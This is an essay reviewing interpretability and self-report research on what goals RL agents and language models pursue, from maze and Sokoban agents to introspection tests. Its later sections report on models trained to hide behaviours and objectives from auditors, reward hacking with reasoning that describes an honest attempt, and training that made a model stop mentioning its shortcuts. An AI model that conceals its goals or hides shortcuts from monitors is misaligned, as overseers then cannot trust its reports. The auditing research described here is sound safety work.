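Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of a maze-solving agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

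Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between two paths. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, and a formula based on three distances predicted its choice 82% of the time. Even after accounting for the number of steps, they found that the agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the straight-line distance to it from the fork was short.

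About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 grids of numbers, called *channels*, each laid out like a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels by eye that had high values wherever the cheese was. To test the label, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in a different place, the agent should act as if the cheese had moved. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, but also some other information that affects the agent's moves.

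The researchers then set one number out of 32,768, at one spot in one channel, to a high value. The agent often headed for the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though the edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right-hand corner. In small mazes with no cheese, the average probability of each step towards a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of finding cheese.

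They could also separately adjust the agent's attraction to the cheese and to the corner. They recorded how the activations changed when cheese was added to a maze, and subtracting that difference made the agent less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there. They could make both edits at once without interference. However, adding the cheese difference did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to go to the corner.

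In this network, channels that can steer the agent track the cheese's real position, yet the agent sometimes ignores the cheese and runs to the corner. These results are evidence against the explanation that the agent wants cheese but wrongly believes it is always in the corner, which behaviour alone could not rule out. That belief might still exist elsewhere in the network, but anyone who proposes it would now have to find it. A simpler description is that both the cheese and the corner attract the agent, and the layout of the maze helps determine which attraction is stronger.

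These tests do not fully justify the label "cheese", because they moved or removed the cheese but did not replace it with something similar. A channel that tracked anything yellow, or anything that stood out in one of the three colour grids the network receives, could have passed them all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments with gems and lines showed that this is a real possibility. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line on a black background. It then preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem. The second preference shows that the agent wasn't simply looking for yellow, or for anything visible in the green grid, since the yellow gem appears in that grid and the red line does not. They suggest that the agent may have recognized the shape of a line and had a weaker preference for green.

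Reaching the cheese also earned the reward and ended the attempt, so the labels "cheese", "the source of reward" and "what ends the attempt" all fit the same channels.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

The maze experiments found something that steers the agent, but they did not show that the agent plans. Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent that, unlike PlaNet, has no built-in part for predicting what its actions will do.

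The researchers trained probes on 3,000 of the agent's games. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would push a box off it later in the game and, if so, in which direction. Another predicted the agent's own steps. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so their accuracy did not come simply from solving the puzzle. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute.

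Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used these routes by building levels with a short way and a long way round. They added activity meaning "never" to squares on the short route, and activity pointing towards the long one. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed. Edits meant to change which way the agent pushed a box worked in 56% to 81% of levels. Random edits of similar size worked in at most 34% of levels.

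In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read a similar agent's plan from its channels without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 held parts of routes for the agent or the boxes. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

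Taufeeque and colleagues could find no clear pattern in 21 of the channels, but their account of the others held up outside the conditions of training. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are fairly short. The researchers reasoned that it would need stronger connections to sustain longer routes, so they multiplied the connections that extend routes by 1.4, and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. One level is a small sample, but a wrong account of the mechanism would have been unlikely to lead them to a change that worked. They also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained with different random seeds.

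These studies partly answer the question Ngo and colleagues left open, since they show that a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner. They also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that any goal can fit any behaviour if one assumes a strange enough planner. The Sokoban agent's mechanism joins boxes to targets and drops blocked routes. This doesn't match a description of the agent as hating to see boxes on targets and always choosing the worst way to avoid it, even though that description could fit its behaviour.

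Researchers still need to establish what the end of the route represents. In training, all the targets looked alike and the agent solved each level by covering them, so the plan would look the same whether the agent was pursuing solved levels, covered targets or boxes on squares with a certain marking. Researchers could try to distinguish these goals by drawing squares that share only some of a target's features and checking whether routes lead there. They could read the routes before the agent's first move. Bush and colleagues found routes even on boards from which they had removed the agent.

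### Mistakes by the network and mistakes in the label

So far, a label has counted as wrong if the pattern responds to something the label leaves out. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue, points out that the mistake may instead be the network's. Suppose a pattern is active for horses and also, once, for a cow at night. The pattern may mean "horse", and the network may have misclassified the cow as a horse. A researcher who relies on correlation will instead relabel the pattern "horse or cow at night", which is the disjunction problem again, or decide that it mixes several meanings. The correlations are the same whether or not the network made a mistake.

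John and Steve borrow a solution from teleosemantics. They suggest that researchers look at what training optimized a pattern to do, as well as what it does. John adds that this may not be the right solution, but it at least deals with misrepresentation, which correlation does not.

One reader objected in the comments that past selection may not exclude the cow. If none of your ancestors saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one. The coin agent's training has the same gap. This reader also wondered whether future selection on a pattern could decide the matter, which comes close to temporal externalism. Another reader doubted that training optimizes individual patterns at all. A network could recognize horses perfectly using parts that each respond to an odd assortment of things, if their errors cancelled out. If a sparse autoencoder finds a "cat" pattern that responds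 to raccoons, the error could also come from the autoencoder, and the network's own way of recognizing cats may not respond to raccoons at all.

The most useful reply, which doesn't rely on history, is that an error should show up in the further predictions that follow from it. If you mistake a cow for a horse in the dark, you will be surprised when someone shines a torch on it, because you expected to see a horse. If you expected either animal, "horse or cow" was a fair description of what you thought.

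Hilton and colleagues found that a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin pattern in their coin agent, and the critic's estimate of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. It seems reasonable to call this a mistake, and we can do so without knowing how the agent was trained. But the shape was next to a wall, so the mistake could have been about a coin or about a coin beside a wall. Appealing to mistakes also works better for beliefs than for goals, because an agent that runs past a coin it doesn't want has made no prediction that could turn out false.

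Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, doubt more generally that looking at mechanisms is the way to discover a language model's beliefs and goals, though they think it has them. As externalists, they hold that failing to find a representation inside a model would not show that the model lacks the thought. Finding a mechanism isn't enough either, because researchers have to interpret what they find. If the image that activates some unit most strongly looks to them like a dog's snout, they may conclude that the unit detects snouts, but the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and "snout" is their label for it. Similarly, if a patch of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

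This is a strong objection to labels that come from looking at pictures. For the CoinRun agent, generating images in this way produced only clouds of colour, so there was no picture to interpret. The objection is weaker against the label on the cheese channels, which is based on what happens when researchers change those channels. The agent then goes roughly where you would expect from the label. Cappelen and Dever allow that such findings could support conclusions about content when combined with further philosophical argument. Landau and Keren describe one way of combining them. On theories like Shea's, a state's content depends partly on which other parts of the system use it and for what, and researchers have to examine the mechanism to find that out.

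### Separating goals before deployment

Labels based on training levels can't distinguish the coin from the end of the level, but researchers can draw new screens, with a coin and no end wall or a wall and no coin, and show them to the finished network. The table lists four labels that fit a pattern equally well in training and describes how the pattern should respond if each label is correct.

| Screen | "Coin" | "End wall" | "Coin at the end wall" | "Coin or end wall" |
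|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, as in training | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| Neither, as in training | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Coin only | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| End wall only | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |

The two artificial screens are enough to separate all four. Once a label passes, researchers can change the pattern in a level where the coin and the wall are in different directions and see whether the agent turns. If it does, they have evidence, before the agent is in use, about what steers it as well as what it detects.

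Patterns in real networks respond in varying degrees, and researchers can test only the labels they have thought of. Some alternative labels are hard to anticipate. Brown and Young found that training an agent to seek one colour or shape could change how much it valued a different one, so testing only the features of the object it was trained to seek would have missed part of what it had learned.

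Interventions can also put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, which weakens them as evidence. Mini and colleagues chose the size of their edit by trying different values on one maze until the agent responded well. Their result shows that the agent can be steered this way, but it is less clear what it implies about the agent's behaviour when nobody interferes. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased their channels' memory, they reduced this problem by letting the network recompute each channel from the previous observation alone, which kept its activity closer to normal.

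Of the four answers to what settles a goal, these methods most help the one that appeals to the finished network's dispositions. The network's response to every artificial screen and every edit is already fixed when training ends. If those responses show that the coin steers the agent and the wall does not, the agent was disposed to pursue the coin before anyone deployed it, and later events have nothing left to settle between those two goals. The tests also reveal facts about the mechanism, which a theory based only on outward behaviour would have to ignore.

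Labels are much less useful for assessing the view that training history settles the goal. The agents from the two imaginary laboratories would give identical results in every test, so even if the wall steered both, someone who holds this view could still say that one wants the coin.

Someone who thinks that nothing settles the goal can accept all these results too, and may find support in some of them. A pattern that responded only to a coin at the end wall would give little reason to say that the agent wanted the coin rather than the wall, or the reverse. In the maze, the tests found that the agent goes for the cheese when the cheese looks close, and often for the corner when it doesn't. That is a definite disposition, and researchers could measure it more precisely with more mazes, but they would still have to decide whether to call it one complicated goal or two simple ones.

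## What a model's statement of its goal can settle

The coin agent cannot say what it wants, but a language model trained to play the same game could, and it might answer "I want the coin". We usually believe people who say such things because we assume they know their own minds without watching themselves act. Content externalism makes that assumption harder to defend, even for people, because they would seem to need evidence about their surroundings or history to know what their thoughts are about.

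### Thoughts that contain other thoughts

Burge argued that thinkers need no such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) illustrates his view with the judgement "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Nobody can make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement is always true. The man on Twin Earth makes a matching judgement about XYZ, because the thought it contains is about XYZ. Neither man can attribute the wrong content to himself. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* compares this to writing "I am thinking that water is wet", which you can't do without also writing "water is wet".

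Suppose the language model uses the same state in its network to steer its play and to answer when researchers ask about its goal. If the training history made that state about the coin, the answer is about the coin too. In the second laboratory, where the points were for reaching the far right, an identical network would go through the same steps, but its answer would be about the right-hand end, so neither network would misidentify its goal.

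However, both networks would print the word "coin", which means coin because of how English speakers use it. On a historical theory, the second network would then make a correct internal judgement but print a false sentence. Burge's guarantee covers the judgement, but not necessarily the sentence the network uses to express it.

The guarantee is also limited to a thought that somebody is having at that moment, and "thinking" here means only having the content in mind. Someone who judges "I want the coin" must have the coin in mind but need not want it. So even a report that worked exactly as Burge describes could be wrong about whether the model has the goal.

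### Telling a goal from its rivals

Boghossian raised a different objection. He imagined that a man called Oscar is moved to Twin Earth in his sleep and doesn't notice. At first Oscar's word "water" still refers to H2O, but after he has lived there long enough, both the word and his thoughts come to be about XYZ. Before and after the change, he can correctly judge that he is thinking that water is wet, but he can't tell by reflection whether that thought is about H2O or XYZ.

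Boghossian used an argument about memory to support his conclusion that Oscar does not know what he thinks. He argued that after the change, Oscar does not know what he was thinking before it, and since he hasn't forgotten anything, he did not know it at the time either. One reply is that people can lose knowledge without forgetting. A driver who sees a barn knows there is a barn nearby, but may stop knowing it on entering a county full of fake barn fronts. Oscar's move could have a similar effect.

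Another reply is that to know something, we need to rule out only the relevant alternatives. Most of us have not moved to Twin Earth, so we don't need to rule that possibility out. Many of Burge's defenders accept that Oscar lacks *comparative knowledge*, the ability to tell his thought's content from that of its Twin Earth counterpart, but hold that he still knows his thought in the way Burge described.

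This concession matters little if the aim is to answer a sceptic who doubts that Oscar can be certain of anything, but it leaves nearly all of the developers' question unanswered. "Right-hand end" is a realistic alternative to "coin", and the one they are worried about. A report that would be equally true in either case doesn't help them tell which goal the system has.

The model has one advantage over Oscar. H2O and XYZ look the same to him, but a coin and a wall look different to anyone who can see the screen. Researchers could describe a level with the coin in the middle, ask the model which way it would go, and check its prediction. As with tests of labels, this would help someone who thinks dispositions settle the goal, but not a historical theorist.

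Some evidence suggests that models can predict themselves in this way. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to predict features of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But this advantage need not come from introspection. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, cite a study of judgements about language in which similarity between models explained most of the advantage.

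### Detecting a planted thought

Burge's guarantee requires the report to draw on the goal itself, so it matters whether models' reports ever draw on the states they describe. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting states in models. In one trial, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It reported the injected thought before it had written anything that could have revealed the injection.

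Lindsey asked whether the model noticed anything unusual because the answer to a simpler question would have proved little. If researchers stimulate the right neurons, a model may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. To answer yes to Lindsey's question when something has been planted, and no when nothing has, the model must in some way detect that its activity is unusual.

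With the concept injected at a suitable layer and strength, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named it about 20% of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could often detect that something odd had happened but could not identify what it was. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

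On Burge's account, a judgement that contains a thought can't get that thought's content wrong, but these models respond to a state and then misname it. Their reports depend on the state causally, as a doctor's diagnosis depends on the disease, so they can be wrong. Even in the successful trial, the planted pattern may have stood for capital letters, for shouting, or for neither in particular, because people online write in capitals to shout. Lindsey could accept "shouting" as correct without deciding which it stood for.

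Training also affects whether models make such reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models detected planted concepts best when answering as the assistant they had been trained to be, and never reported one when none had been planted. The paper concludes that the ability comes largely from training done after a model learns to predict text. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) directly trained a much smaller model to make these reports, and the model correctly named "volcano", a concept that had not come up in that training.

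### Choosing first and reporting later

Unlike a planted concept, which lasts for a moment, a goal is supposed to persist. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the example of a model that had learned to write insecure code and could state "The code I write is insecure".

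Such descriptions can also track later changes in the model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models misaligned by fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, then moved back towards describing themselves as aligned after further training improved them. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia and weaker in models trained on code. These models did better than Oscar, but their task was easier, because retraining changed their weights and behaviour along with what they were supposed to describe.

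Atkinson and colleagues measured the gap between doing and saying more exactly. They trained the language model Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who is buying a washing machine. Each character has a hidden list of five weights p, one for each attribute of the product, and prefers the option x with the higher score

U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

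where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest values that attribute i can take. Take a simplified character who cares about only two things in a hotel. Guest ratings run from 1 to 5 and have a weight of 100, and noise runs from 30 to 70 decibels and has a weight of −50. A hotel with a rating of 4 and 50 decibels scores 75 − 25 = 50. One with a rating of 3 and 40 decibels scores 50 − 12.5 = 37.5, so the character prefers the first.

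In training, the model saw only pairs of options and the right choice. The researchers then inferred the weights it was using from its choices, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it had weighted each attribute. After 1,000 steps of training, the model chose quite well but described its choices badly. The weights behind its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, even though nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

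Part of the difference seems to come from where the network stored the preferences. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, they found that the later version relied on layers five or six earlier than the first version did. A smaller model never learned to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it is stored early enough for the parts that produce descriptions to use it.

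They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, where only one model in each pair reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. This is good evidence that the accurate reports tended to draw on what drove the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot establish whether this is true of any single model. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose answers are right for unrelated reasons.

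The experiment's design avoids the coin problem. The researchers drew each attribute's value separately, so one could tell from the choices whether a character cared about price or noise. If the noisier machine had always been cheaper, many combinations of weights would have fitted every choice in training. An accurate report would then have had to describe how the model would choose between machines unlike any it had seen. The model was also choosing on behalf of Gregor Samsa, so going from his preferences to a goal of the model's own takes a further step.

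### Training the words without the deeds

Developers can also change what a model says about itself without changing its behaviour much. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting a country's interests. Many of these models readily confessed when asked. The researchers had another model rewrite the confessions to remove the admissions, then trained the models on the rewritten answers, along with examples of the hidden behaviour so that it would persist. The models then confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their hidden behaviour more than the original model did.

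Sheshadri and colleagues compared ways of finding the behaviours by giving an AI investigator different tools and ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The figure rose to 58% when a second AI system also wrote varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. When the investigator had to write such openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than the varied openings. The training had taught the models what to say as an assistant, but given a wide range of openings, the same weights could still produce other text that revealed the behaviour.

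*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more ambitious test, of a hidden goal rather than a single habit. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of a *reward model*, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the trained model. Three worked out the hidden objective, using methods that included examining the model's internals and training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not work it out.

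In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get a copy of this model, rebuilt by other researchers on an open model, to describe itself. They gave hundreds of models known behaviours, then trained one small set of extra weights, an *adapter*, that made each of those models state its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the rebuilt model and asked it 100 general questions, its answers described 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias it had picked up without direct training. None of the answers stated that the model was trying to get high scores from the reward model.

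This silence has at least two explanations. The adapter was trained on models with one behaviour each, so it may have been good at reporting habits but bad at reporting whatever connected them. Or the model may have had many habits and no single aim behind them. The bias the model picked up without direct training is some evidence for a common aim, but the self-report alone can't establish which explanation is right.

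The adapter also worked less well on behaviours the model already had before the adapter was trained. In two tests, models reported a newly added behaviour in 22% and 26% of answers, but in only 8% and 10% when the behaviour had been there throughout. It may therefore be harder to get a model to report a goal it acquired early than one it acquired recently.

Google found that it had accidentally trained a model to mention its shortcuts less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report. Over the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took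 without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

The comparison makes it likely that the penalty caused the model to leave some shortcuts unmentioned. The run was small and produced no released model, and the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end. But a developer who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. METR relied heavily on written reasoning to work out the goals of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and such evidence is much weaker if training has penalized what a model writes in its reasoning.

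A penalty can have this effect without being aimed at shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers penalized a model for moving too far from its original outputs. The model learned to cheat on its tasks, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them.

Training can also make a model's reports more honest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes, and the model then tended to confess to hidden objectives when questioned. But the tasks had given the model those objectives, so it could confess by repeating its instructions, which is easier than reporting a goal that training has left in the weights.

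### Whether a statement can make itself true

Stating a goal might also help give a model that goal. If a model writes "my goal is to reach the coin" at the start of a long task, the sentence becomes part of its input for every later step, and the model may check its plans against it. If it saves the sentence in a notes file, later sessions will start from it too. Similarly, people who announce that they are giving up smoking may stick to it partly because they said so.

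There is good evidence that descriptions can produce the behaviour they describe. For half of the models in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues implanted the behaviour without demonstrations, by training the model on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an AI system called PRISM-4 showed that behaviour. When they later told the model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved that way. A single sentence in a model's own notes is a much weaker influence than 40,000 documents, but it influences the model at the moment it acts.

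Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to revise their goals by thinking about them. An agent that breaks a task into parts works better if it asks what each part is for. The same habit could lead it to ask what the whole task is for, and why it follows users' requests at all. Training gives no explicit answer, so the agent would have to construct one. An agent with a lasting memory could record its answer and act on it from then on.

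One objection is that reasoning about a drive does not remove it. You can understand why you get thirsty and still be thirsty, and a model may likewise keep its drive to follow instructions, which developers have put enormous effort into training. But hunger strikers remain hungry and still act on a goal they reached by reasoning. A more practical objection is that developers can keep reminding an agent of its current task, or limit what it remembers, so that its conclusions do not last. How often reasoning will change what a model pursues is still mostly speculation, but it requires only that the model's conclusions about its goal can influence its later actions.

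Suppose a model reflects for a while, writes "what I really want is the coin", and afterwards goes for coins. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so a second copy starting from the same point might have concluded that it wanted to reach the right-hand end, and done that instead. If so, the weights had fixed only how likely each outcome was, and it is more natural to say that the statement gave the model a goal than that it revealed one.

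A temporal externalist could disagree, because a model that reflects on its goals is much more like Edwin, the islander, than a frozen game player is. But the second copy, which went for the right-hand end, again raises the problem of two copies with different futures.

Researchers can test how much a model's statement of its goal affects its behavior by replacing the statement. They could write "my goal is to reach the right-hand end" into the model's notes and watch what it does. If the model follows whatever the notes say, the statement is acting as an instruction, and the model's own version was weak evidence of an earlier goal. If the model rejects or ignores the new statement, something else is guiding its behavior.

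Models can sometimes detect that words attributed to them are not their own. Lindsey put the out-of-place word "bread" into a Claude model's reply, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept "bread" in the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. Its claim about its intentions therefore depended on its internal state, as one would hope, but Lindsey had made up the intention it claimed here.

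### When a report and a label disagree

Suppose the language model's stated goal is the coin, but researchers who have examined its network conclude that a pattern they label "end wall" steers its play. The researchers could change that pattern and see whether the model's play and its stated goal change.

| When researchers change the "end wall" pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The play and the report both change | Both draw on the pattern |
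| Only the play changes | The report comes from somewhere else |
| Only the report changes | The pattern affects what the model says, not how it plays |
| Neither changes | The pattern is idle, or the network has another way of doing the same thing |

If only the play changes, the label is a better basis for predicting the play than the model's report. This was roughly the case for the model that Atkinson and colleagues examined at step 1,000. But the internal evidence may not always be more reliable. If the model correctly predicts where it will go in a new level and the prediction based on the label is wrong, the label is probably wrong or incomplete.

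The report and the label may also both be correct. On a historical theory, "I want the coin" can state the model's goal while "end wall" describes how it navigates. Someone who thinks dispositions settle the goal would reject the report if the model ran past every coin. And if the character that answers questions doesn't control the play, there may be no single goal for the report and the label to describe. The coin agent was similarly divided, since its critic assigned high value to the wall while its actor kept moving right.

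Agreement between the model's report and the label is less reassuring than it looks, because both can come from the same source rather than from independent evidence about the goal. Nothing in training forced the model or the researchers to separate the coin from the wall. People who write about such games say that the player collects coins. The model learned this description from their text, and researchers who look at the screen use it too. If another language model wrote the label, it learned from much the same text.

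Adapters add another shared source, since they learn to report behaviours in the terms researchers used to describe them. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapters on models secretly trained, using other people's methods, to answer harmful requests written in code. In seven of nine cases, the reports revealed at least once that the model complied with harmful requests, but they did not mention the codes. The codes' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to produce.

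Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built an adapter that uses a model's fine-tuning data. It detected all seven implanted behaviours and roughly halved the earlier adapter's rate of false reports. When such a report matches a label that researchers chose by looking at the same data, the match adds little information. The adapter also detected broad misalignment, which is more informative because the data alone would not have led anyone to expect it.

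Researchers can make agreement between the model's statement and the label stronger evidence by testing both on cases that training never covered. Before moving the coin, they can record the destination the model states and the one the label implies, and then run the level. If both predictions are right across many levels in which the coin and the wall are apart, their agreement can no longer be due to the coin and the wall always having appeared together.
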